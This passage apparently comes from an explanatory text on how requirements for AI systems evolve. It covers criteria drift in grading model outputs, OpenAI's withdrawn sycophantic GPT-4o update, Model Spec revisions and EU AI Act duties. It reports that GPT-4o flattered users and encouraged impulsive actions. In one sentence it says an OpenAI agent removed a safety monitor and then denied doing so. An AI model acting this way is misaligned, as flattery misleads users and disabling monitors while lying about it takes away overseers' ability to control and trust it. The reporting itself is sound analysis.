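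Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities. The rule on hashtags also turned out to be ambiguous. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. If a tweet contained "#Nike", another wanted the program to leave Nike out, while a third wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign.

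Two participants graded some outputs before choosing any criteria, and in doing so one of them found rules that were not in the prompt. But grading first did not stop the drift, and participants went back to change earlier grades. One participant instead twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether EvalGen's checks matched their grades, participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria.

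### Plans that fix all criteria first

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle the criteria for judging a system until they have judged some of its outputs. A common plan is to agree on the criteria first, have people grade examples by them, and then build and test the system. This plan assumes that the criteria do not depend on the system's outputs.

One participant suggested making everybody look at 20 examples first. That would help with common faults. If a fault occurs in a share f of outputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n examples is

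1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

Someone who reads 20 outputs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of outputs, but only an 18% chance if the fault affects 1%. Raising that 18% to 95% takes about 300 outputs. A team that reads outputs by hand will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, but a service with a million outputs a day will produce it about ten times daily. People will therefore think of some criteria only after release.

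The first list of criteria is still necessary, because without one the participants had nothing to grade by. But it is a draft, and when it changes, someone has to review the grades given under the old list. The same applies when a vendor replaces the model, because a new model can make new kinds of mistakes that the old criteria and test set don't cover.

Some requirements are more likely than others to change with use. Watching recordings gives the carmaker a reason to change what counts as unwanted braking, but not to change the 95% figure. Criteria that depend on taste, tone or usefulness are likely to change most.

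It is unclear whether criteria ever settle. Shankar and colleagues considered whether their participants just needed another hour or two, but doubted it because the participants had adapted their criteria to the behaviour of a particular model. They compare this to judges, who keep changing how they apply a standard as new cases arrive, and to teachers, who revise a marking scheme as they read more of their students' work. The study can't settle the question, because only three of the nine participants went back to revise their criteria in the tool, and nobody used the checks in a product. In a longer study, the same people could grade the same outputs every month, and researchers could count the verdicts that change. New kinds of fault should become rarer while the model and its uses stay the same, though many vendors replace their models within months.

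### OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o

A much larger case began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

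OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update passed its checks.

| Check before release | What it measured | What it revealed about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, on stored test sets | Nothing; the results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing; no release test tracked flattery |
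| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model seemed helpful and respectful in conversation | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody named flattery as the problem |
| A/B test with a small group of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like the new version |

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the good numbers. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

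The cause was probably a combination of changes. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

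A weighted sum with invented figures shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the frank answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3w. Once w exceeds one third, training favours flattery, even though the main signal's scores have not changed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

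The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the new training signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, their ratings will train the model to flatter and then count in its favour in the test.

OpenAI already had a written requirement against flattery in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on the subject. In this respect the update was a regression against an existing requirement, which OpenAI did not test before release, rather than a case of criteria drift.

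OpenAI revised its criteria for releasing a model and added tests for flattery. It also committed to treating hallucination (the invention of facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. In some cases, volunteers would try a model before its general release. OpenAI had not announced this update in advance, so it also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

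OpenAI also found that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company said it had not seen as much a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This new use made the existing requirement to avoid flattery more important, because flattery does little harm in an answer about a line of code but is dangerous when somebody asks whether to stop taking medication.

Monitoring after release remained necessary. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, within a week of deploying it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring found that more content was triggering safety flags. Flattery also remained a problem. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed the GPT-6 model that free users receive, partly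 to make it less flattering.

### Public documents on intended behaviour

The Model Spec is a set of requirements in the ordinary sense, but it covers a model with millions of uses. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override its root-level rules in a conversation. Users can override user-level rules by asking explicitly, and even hints from context can override the weakest rules, called guidelines. OpenAI's notes and Releasebot's copies of them give the dates of five recent revisions.

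| Date | Main changes | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Rules for agents, including agreed limits on what they may do; a new top level of authority | Models had begun to take actions as well as chat; public comments |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania; a section against emotional reliance on the model | Users' well-being |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Teenagers' needs |
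| 18 August 2026 | More on how models should relate to teenagers; a section on being clear about capabilities and limits | Clarity; some guidance applied only to older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganisation around five values; removal of most rules on style | More capable models with more consequential tasks |

Several of these revisions address uses that had grown since OpenAI first wrote the rules. The section on emotional reliance covers people who treat the model as a companion, and OpenAI added it six months after the GPT-4o withdrawal. OpenAI does not attribute the section to the withdrawal in its notes, although it named emotional reliance as a concern at the time.

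Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a version that explains at length the reasons for the company's intentions. *Claude's Constitution* makes the document the final authority on how Claude should behave, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. The constitution covers the general-purpose models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution, for example in the technical documents that accompany its models.

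Rules for users also change with experience. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathers scattered prohibitions on deceptive campaigns into one section, after the company found state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, so the revision mostly clarifies an existing rule.

### The Model Spec of 29 October 2026

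The latest revision organises the Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they have to exercise judgement in situations their instructions do not cover.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to work out what a user wants. Most rules on style are gone, because style should now adapt to the user. But the model should still approach questions objectively unless the user explicitly asks it to take a side, and it should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. The April 2025 update failed to distinguish what people ask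 for from what they would like to hear. People's ratings are evidence of what they want, but people can also give high ratings to answers they would reject on reflection.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar in substance to the old one. He criticised many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give little guidance on hard cases. He also objected that OpenAI had treated sections on loving humanity and being curious as matters of style and removed them.

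One change Mowshowitz found concerns the side effects of an agent's actions, such as files it deletes while doing another task. The rule that a model should control and report side effects moved from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. According to Claude Opus, which he consulted, this is no real change, given what users could already permit. The new version also has a root-level rule that a model should treat side effects as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

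OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

### Moving the standard after seeing the results

Developers who can revise their criteria after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass. The participants who first required only proper nouns and later accepted mostly proper nouns made the program look better without improving it. They may have been right that the first rule was too strict, but a developer could make the same change just to meet a deadline.

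Suppose a new test contains 10,000 pedestrians and the detector finds 9,400, or 94%. The engineers study the misses and notice that the detector missed 150 of the 250 pedestrians who were more than 60 metres away. They argue that nobody needs to brake for people that far away, and exclude all 250 from the test. The detector has then found 9,300 of the remaining 9,750, or 95.4%, and passes.

One safeguard, as with a new labelling rule, is to keep the old version and report results under both. The carmaker would then publish both 94% and 95.4%, and readers could judge the exclusion. OpenAI keeps old versions of the Model Spec public, such as the one dated 27 October (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2025, it also released the source text and a set of test prompts in a public repository. The rule on side effects shows the benefit. In its release note of 29 October, OpenAI said only that it had revised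 the guidance, but its changelog records the rule's move to user level, and Mowshowitz drew attention to the move.

Dated documents, like numbered labelling guidelines, are less useful if nobody records which version applied to which model. The GPT-4o case also shows that a requirement can be public, dated and clear without anyone testing for it.

Another safeguard is to test the revised criterion on held-out cases, which nobody looked at while revising it. Suppose a team tries ten independent revisions, each with a 5% chance of passing an inadequate detector by luck. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. If the team must choose one revision and test it once on fresh images, the chance is 5%.

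Testing on held-out cases guards against lucky results but not against a lowered standard. The detector would probably pass again on new images if the team excluded distant pedestrians there too, because they are harder to detect. Engineers also need a new set of cases each time they study the current ones and revise the criteria. Published test prompts have a similar weakness because they can end up in the next model's training data.

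The remaining safeguard is a stated reason that others can check without knowing the test results. The distance rule has such a reason. A car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 62 metres from 100 km/h. The exclusion is therefore defensible if the operating domain covers only town streets, but not if it includes fast country roads, where a car travelling at 100 km/h couldn't stop in time for a person 60 metres away.

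Reasons are harder to check when the criterion is that a model should be honest or act with care. Flattery can't be measured the way stopping distance can, and the company that wants to release the model also writes the reasons. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that little independent guidance exists for drafting model specs and lists eight open problems.

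It also matters whether a revision makes a requirement easier or harder to meet. When OpenAI made personality problems a reason to block a release, it made its own releases harder to approve, so that change is hard to read as an excuse. A revision that turns a failed release into a passing one deserves more suspicion, and the carmaker could require someone outside the development team to approve it. Refusing all such revisions would also cause problems, as with the participant who marked acceptable outputs as bad to stay consistent. The carmaker's car, for example, would keep braking at every bus stop on a bend.

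## How new law becomes a requirement on a model

The carmaker can decide for itself whether its cars should brake at bus stops, but it has less freedom when a legislature imposes a duty. Statutes seldom contain a figure that an engineer can test against, so several people have to interpret the duty before it becomes a requirement on a model, and any of them may later change their interpretation.

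The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or road traffic safety. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as lifts or medical devices, that fall under the product laws in Annex I and need an outside body's approval.

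Most of the Act does not apply directly to cars, because the EU's car laws are listed in Section B of Annex I. Lawmakers intend to add matching requirements to those laws later. But suppose the carmaker also sells its detector to a city, which uses it to hold cars at a red light while someone is still on a pedestrian crossing. The Act then applies directly to the detector, because it is a safety component in road traffic.

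### From "appropriate" to a number

Six steps lead from the Act to the records of a test. The figures for the crossing are invented.

| Step | Who decides | Accuracy at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | European Parliament and Council | "An appropriate level of accuracy" |
| Guideline | European Commission | A draft on which systems are high-risk, with no advice on accuracy |
| Technical standard | CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | A draft on how to evaluate computer vision |
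| Company requirement | The carmaker | Find at least 99.86% of people still on the crossing |
| Test | The carmaker's engineers | About 2,200 recorded pedestrians without a miss |
| Stored evidence | The carmaker | Test reports, data records, instructions and logs |

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces Article 15 as amended in July 2026. The article requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, but it contains no figures. Article 9 requires the provider, here the carmaker, to define measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, then test the system against them. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who makes that judgment.

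The carmaker therefore has to choose the number, and it can start from the harm it wants to prevent. Let N be the number of people per year who are still on the crossing when the lights are due to change, c the chance that missing one of them leads to a collision, and a the number of collisions per year that the carmaker judges acceptable. The detection rate must then be at least

r = 1 − a / (N × c)

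Suppose two people a day are still on the crossing, so N is 730, and drivers stop in time in 49 of 50 cases, so c is 0.02. If the carmaker accepts one collision in 50 years, a is also 0.02 and r is 99.86%. A detector that finds 95% of these people would result in about 0.7 collisions a year. But if drivers stop in 499 of 500 cases, a detection rate of 98.6% is enough. The threshold depends on a domain assumption about drivers as well as a moral judgement about collisions. An engineer who inherits only the 99.86% figure cannot tell that it has to change if the city raises the speed limit.

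The detector has to find about 2,200 people without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its true detection rate is at least 99.86%. The carmaker must set this threshold before the test, which rules out adjustments like the one that raised 94% to 95.4% by excluding distant pedestrians afterwards. The carmaker may still revise the threshold and test again, because Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review.

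What counts as "appropriate" can also change while the text of the Act stays the same. Article 8 ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If other companies start selling detectors that miss far fewer people, a level of accuracy that was appropriate in 2027 may no longer be appropriate in 2030.

Guidelines could narrow the carmaker's choice but have not yet done so. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May. The draft helps companies decide whether a system is high-risk but does not cover the requirements that high-risk systems must meet. The Commission must also write guidelines on those requirements.

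Technical standards are the usual way to make such a duty precise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on it is a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the company does not meet them. An annex maps each legal requirement to clauses of the standard, which helps a company trace its own requirements back to the Act.

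A standard on accuracy would probably still not set the threshold. Article 15 covers crossings, medical scans and recruitment software, and no single detection rate suits them all. A standard can specify how to count a miss, sample the test data and report uncertainty, but the values of a and c differ from one crossing to the next.

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. The carmaker would assess its own detector, because among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor. A market authority could challenge the result later.

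### Duties on data and evidence

Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors and as complete as possible. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will work. The carmaker's existing images show people from windscreen height, while the crossing camera looks down from a pole. So the carmaker needs new images and must again decide how many wheelchair users or rainy nights are sufficient.

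The same article covers the assumptions behind the data, including what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Developers in earlier examples left such domain assumptions unwritten. The carmaker might write down that the camera sees the whole crossing and that the street lamps stay on all night. If the city then switches the lamps off, someone can find the assumption that has failed.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows compliance and stays up to date. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events throughout its life, including signs of a new risk. The instructions for use must give the level of accuracy, the metric used and any known circumstances that could affect it. Once the carmaker prints "99.86%" in the instructions, it has also promised that figure to the city.

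However, providers must delete some evidence. Article 4a, added by the amendment of July 2026, lets them use sensitive personal data to look for bias if no other data will do. Suppose the carmaker labels which people in its test videos have a disability, to check that the detector finds them as often as other people. If those labels count as health data, the carmaker must delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. When it later retrains the detector, it can't use those labels to compare the old and new versions. It has to collect the labels again or find a test that doesn't need them.

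### The dates move and the standards are late

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates. Parliament voted on it in June, and it is dated 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline.

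| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as the crossing detector | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the supporting standards in 2025, but by October 2026 they had published only one, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI, in any sector. The Official Journal published a reference to the standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore rely on the legal presumption for how it organises its work, but not for the accuracy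 of its model.

The standards that bear most directly on a model were still drafts in July 2026, as a list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official standards portal, shows. They include prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18281 on the accuracy of computer vision. (The letters "pr" mark a draft.)

Companies can work from drafts, but drafts change. In an older list from Portail Qualité, prEN 18229-2 is the standard on accuracy and robustness. In the list of July 2026, the same number belongs to a standard on transparency. If an engineer had used the older list to write "accuracy as in prEN 18229-2" into the crossing detector's requirements, the requirement would now refer to the transparency standard, although nobody had edited it. Recording the draft's date and title would prevent the confusion.

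The regulation also changed which law applies to some systems by moving the EU's machinery law from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B, beside the car laws. If the carmaker also sells its detector for warehouse trucks, its duties for that use will come from the machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, following the AI Act's harmonised standards will give the same legal presumption.

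### Systems already on the market

The postponement also enlarged an exemption. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling others of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same.

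Before the final text appeared, the law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the provisions still used 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, so systems launched during the delay would not have been exempt. The adopted text ties the cut-off to the new dates, which gives companies 16 more months, or 24 for AI in regulated products, to launch systems that may stay outside the rules.

Suppose the carmaker sells its first crossing detector to a private toll-road operator on 1 December 2027. It can sell the same model to other private operators for years without meeting Article 15. A competitor that makes its first sale two days later must comply from the start. The exemption for systems meant for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, so the city's detector must comply by then.

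This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Leaving it alone is a particular problem for machine learning, since all four of the clinical models that Kopanitsa followed got worse while nobody updated them. In the earlier example of the bank's €50,000 update, retraining paid off once the model was more than 12.5% likely to be outdated. If the update also ends the exemption, and compliance costs another €150,000, that threshold rises to 50%.

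The strength of the incentive depends on whether retraining counts as a "significant change in design". The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, treat that phrase as equivalent to "substantial modification", the term that also determines when an update needs new approval. Other pressures work against the incentive. A toll-road operator can demand compliance in its contract, and the carmaker may have to pay damages if its detector causes a collision.

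### The dispute over the delay

The Commission argued that companies could not sensibly prepare for rules without the tools to apply them. It first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date, but the standards may not be ready by then.

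In the regulation's recitals, the lawmakers say they postponed the date because standards and guidance were late and national authorities and assessment systems were set up late. They argue that these delays together had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly. They also warn that without standards and guidance, member states might apply the rules differently.

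Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, named after the reform package, disputes the emphasis on standards. Standards are voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, so the rules could legally apply without them. But the rules could not work without national authorities to enforce them, and Caroli therefore considers the member states' delays the more important factor.

Critics also object that more time does not fix faults in the Act itself. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that standards meant for every sector, from healthcare to law enforcement, may suit one and be almost meaningless in another. Few bodies are yet qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once. A company that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. Raposo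 adds that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, also argues that a delay "is not a solution" to rules that have become too complicated.

Some critics object to the delay because they want the protections sooner. Agent Liability EU (2026), a website on AI compliance, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of the delay and the exemption for existing systems "a loophole".

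The Commission's argument holds for the method of measuring the crossing detector's misses. If the carmaker invents its own way of counting them and the final standard requires another, it has to repeat its tests and perhaps relabel its videos. The argument is weaker for the threshold, because the carmaker will have to decide which risk is acceptable even after the standard appears. It also doesn't need a standard to write down its assumptions or check how often the detector finds wheelchair users. If it postpones this work until late 2027, it builds up compliance debt, the legal counterpart of requirements debt.

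### Finding what an amendment changed

When a law changes, a company has to find the changed passages, work out what they mean and identify the software requirements that depend on them. *AI-enabled Regulatory Change Analysis of Legal Requirements* (Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues, 2024) presents MURCIA, a tool that uses a language model for the first two tasks.

One example comes from the EU's law on managers of alternative investment funds. The 2011 text required authorities to tell a manager "without undue delay" if a planned change would break the rules. In 2019 the legislature itself replaced that vague term with a number, requiring authorities to tell the manager "within 15 working days" of receiving all the information. A fund manager's software may now need to add a timer for those 15 working days.

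MURCIA splits the old and new versions of a law into sentences. An ordinary text comparison pairs the sentences and sorts them into unchanged, modified, added and deleted. The language model then analyses each changed pair at three levels. It first identifies the words that changed. Next it labels what the phrases refer to, such as a person, a document or a time. Finally it interprets the legal rule by identifying who must do what, for whom, under which conditions and within which limits. In the example, it should report that a limit on an existing duty has changed.

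The researchers built their test data from four EU financial laws, whose 25 revisions affected 1,293 provisions. A law student spent 78 hours over three months marking the kinds of change in each one. For two of the laws, the researchers compared the student's labels with an expert's. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.77 for what the phrases referred to and 0.68 for the legal rules. It was lowest, at 0.44, for the limits on a duty, such as "within five days", which are often what a programmer most needs to know.

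The table gives the results that the researchers highlight, all with GPT-4.

| Task | Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the changed words | 35 pairs from one law | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| Label what phrases refer to | 152 pairs from three laws | 88.8% | 92.9% |
| Interpret the legal rule | The same 152 pairs | 77.5% | 91.1% |

Recall matters most, since a lawyer can discard a false alarm more easily than notice a missing change. The recall figure for changed words comes from a small test. The tool reported 49 changes, six of them false, and missed three. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere between about 82% and 98%. Scoring on the other two tasks was lenient, because the tool got credit for naming a kind of element that the student had marked as changed, whether or not it had identified the change correctly. Newer language models would probably score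 higher.

One gap that matters more than the age of the model is that MURCIA needs the full new text of the law, while an amending law often contains only instructions for editing the old one. For example, someone who reads only the line deleting point 1 in Annex I cannot tell that it concerns machinery, or that the machinery law reappears in Section B. For the AI Act, the EU has published a consolidated text that could serve as input.

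MURCIA also does not trace a changed provision to the company's software requirements that it affects. Abualhaija and colleagues leave that to a later step, which needs recorded links from each requirement to its legal source. If the carmaker had recorded that its 99.86% figure comes from Articles 9 and 15, an engineer could go straight to the figure when either article changed. Without that record, the carmaker would have to search its documents by hand, even if the tool reported every amendment correctly.

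### One model under several laws

A company often sells the same model in several products and countries, where the laws differ in content and timing. The US braking standard, for example, specifies daylight and darkness as conditions, while the AI Act leaves the provider to work out which conditions matter.

| Where the detector works | Main source of its legal requirements | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
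| Cars in the US | The federal braking standard | September 2029, or 2031 if the regulator's proposal succeeds |
| Cars in the EU | EU car laws, once lawmakers add requirements that match the AI Act's | No date in the amending regulation |
| Crossings in the EU | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Warehouse trucks in the EU, if high-risk | The machinery law, once the Commission adds AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

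The simplest approach is to build one model that meets the strictest rule for each condition. A detector good enough for dark American roads should also pass a daylight-only test. The company then avoids maintaining several versions, but customers in countries with looser rules may pay for performance their law doesn't require.

It fails when two rules pull in opposite directions. Suppose one country requires cars to detect at least 96% of pedestrians, while another allows no more than two false brakings per 10,000 kilometres. The carmaker can adjust the confidence that the model needs before it marks a person:

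| Confidence cutoff | Pedestrians found | False brakings per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 4 |
| 0.4 | 96% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1 |

Any cutoff up to 0.4 meets the first country's requirement but causes too many false brakings for the second. With any higher cutoff, the model detects too few pedestrians for the first. Until the carmaker has a better model, it needs a different cutoff for each country, each with its own requirement, test results and documents. Whenever it retrains the model, it has to repeat both tests, and a new version that passes in one country may fail in the other.

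## Which updates need fresh approval

When the carmaker retrains its crossing detector, it has to check that the new version still finds 99.86% of the people on the crossing. It also has to work out whether its conformity assessment covers the new version, because the assessment is based on tests of one model and the carmaker may replace that model several times a year.

Regulators designed their procedures for products that change less often than machine-learning models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. To change the device, its maker generally has to make another submission. Patients would wait months for better models if the regulator reviewed every retraining, but without any reviews, the model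 in use would soon differ from the one approved. The EU and the US both try to avoid these problems by letting makers declare some changes in advance.

### The EU's test

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

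Article 43(4) also makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change in such a system or its performance does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it during the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

The word "affect" can be read in two ways. Suppose an unplanned retraining raises the crossing detector's rate from 99.86% to 99.90%. One could argue that the change has not affected compliance, because the detector still complies, or that any change in accuracy affects compliance with an article about accuracy. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) traces the definition to the EU's general product rules, which favour the narrower reading. Under the Commission's "Blue Guide" to those rules, an unforeseen change makes a new product only if it creates a different hazard or raises the level of risk.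 Software updates count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the maker need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. However, the Blue Guide is advice, and a court could read the AI Act more strictly.

CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Its paper is part of a series to which several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input. The author, Daniel Schnurr, writes in a personal capacity, and CERRE says the members are not responsible for the contents. The members' involvement matters most for the paper's recommendation that routine updates should not normally need a new assessment, since companies that update their systems often would benefit from such a rule.

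Article 25 determines who must carry out the new assessment. As datalawgy explains, a company other than the original provider takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the last two cases, the original provider must give the new one the information and technical access it needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

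The Commission is preparing guidelines on substantial modification but had not published them when CERRE's paper came out in June 2026. The nearest model may be the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, which defines substantial modification in almost the same way. The Commission has published practical guidance on that law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). CERRE describes a draft under which the test was whether a software update opens new routes of attack or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. The same method could work for the AI Act, but it would need to cover more than security, because an update can make a hiring tool less fair without making it easier to hack.

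### One hiring tool, five changes

CERRE tests the rules on an invented case. A retailer buys a high-risk AI system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and the system has passed a conformity assessment for that purpose. The table shows how the rules apply to five changes.

| Change | Who makes it | Does the system need a new assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Rank current staff for promotion as well, and analyse applicants' videos | The retailer | Very probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
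| Rank applicants for every job the retailer advertises | The retailer | Unclear |
| Retrain on the last twelve months of applications | The retailer | No if planned; otherwise it depends on the effects |
| Change the scoring weights and lower the cutoff for the shortlist | The retailer, through the vendor's settings | Unclear |
| Replace the underlying general-purpose model | The vendor | No if planned; otherwise probably, if accuracy changes much |

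Using the model for promotions is the clearest case. The Act lists promotion as a separate high-risk use, so the retailer has changed the model's purpose. The retailer has also added performance reviews and attendance records, which the model was not trained or validated on. Under Article 25, the retailer becomes the provider and has to assess a model that another company built, so it will need the vendor's documents.

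Using the tool for every advertised job is harder to classify, because the purpose is still recruitment. But the vendor assessed the tool against a competency profile for entry-level shop work, and a profile that suits cashiers may lead the tool to rank accountants badly. CERRE asks for guidance on how far a provider or its customer can extend a purpose within a single listed use. Until that guidance exists, the purpose written in the assessment is the safest reference. If that purpose specifies entry-level jobs, the retailer has little basis for claiming that the assessment covers accountants.

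Routine retraining uses the same kind of data for the same purpose, so the only question is whether it affects compliance. CERRE notes that retraining may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. If the vendor planned for yearly retraining and set limits on such shifts, a new version within those limits needs no new assessment. Without such a plan, someone has to decide how large a shift must be to affect compliance, because the Act sets no threshold.

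New scoring weights can do more harm than retraining, although they change neither code nor training data. Suppose the tool shortlists 20% of men and 19% of women. The retailer then gives more weight to unbroken employment, and the tool shortlists 20% of men and 14% of women. The vendor built the settings for customers to use, but it can convincingly claim to have foreseen the change only if it tested the settings the retailer chose. Providing a slider that runs from 0 to 100 does not mean the vendor assessed every position.

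A vendor that replaces the underlying model remains the provider, so the only question is whether the system needs a new assessment. In CERRE's example, the replacement significantly affects accuracy. A sentence in the original documents such as "we may update the underlying model" would be a weak argument against reassessment, because it doesn't specify what the new model must achieve. Researchers have measured regressions after model updates, which is a reason to require more than that.

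A vendor may also want to try the new version on a few real applicants first. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 allows such trials under conditions that include a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE points out that an ordinary A/B test inside an existing service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counted as deployment, the vendor would need the new assessment before it had the evidence to decide whether the update was worth releasing.

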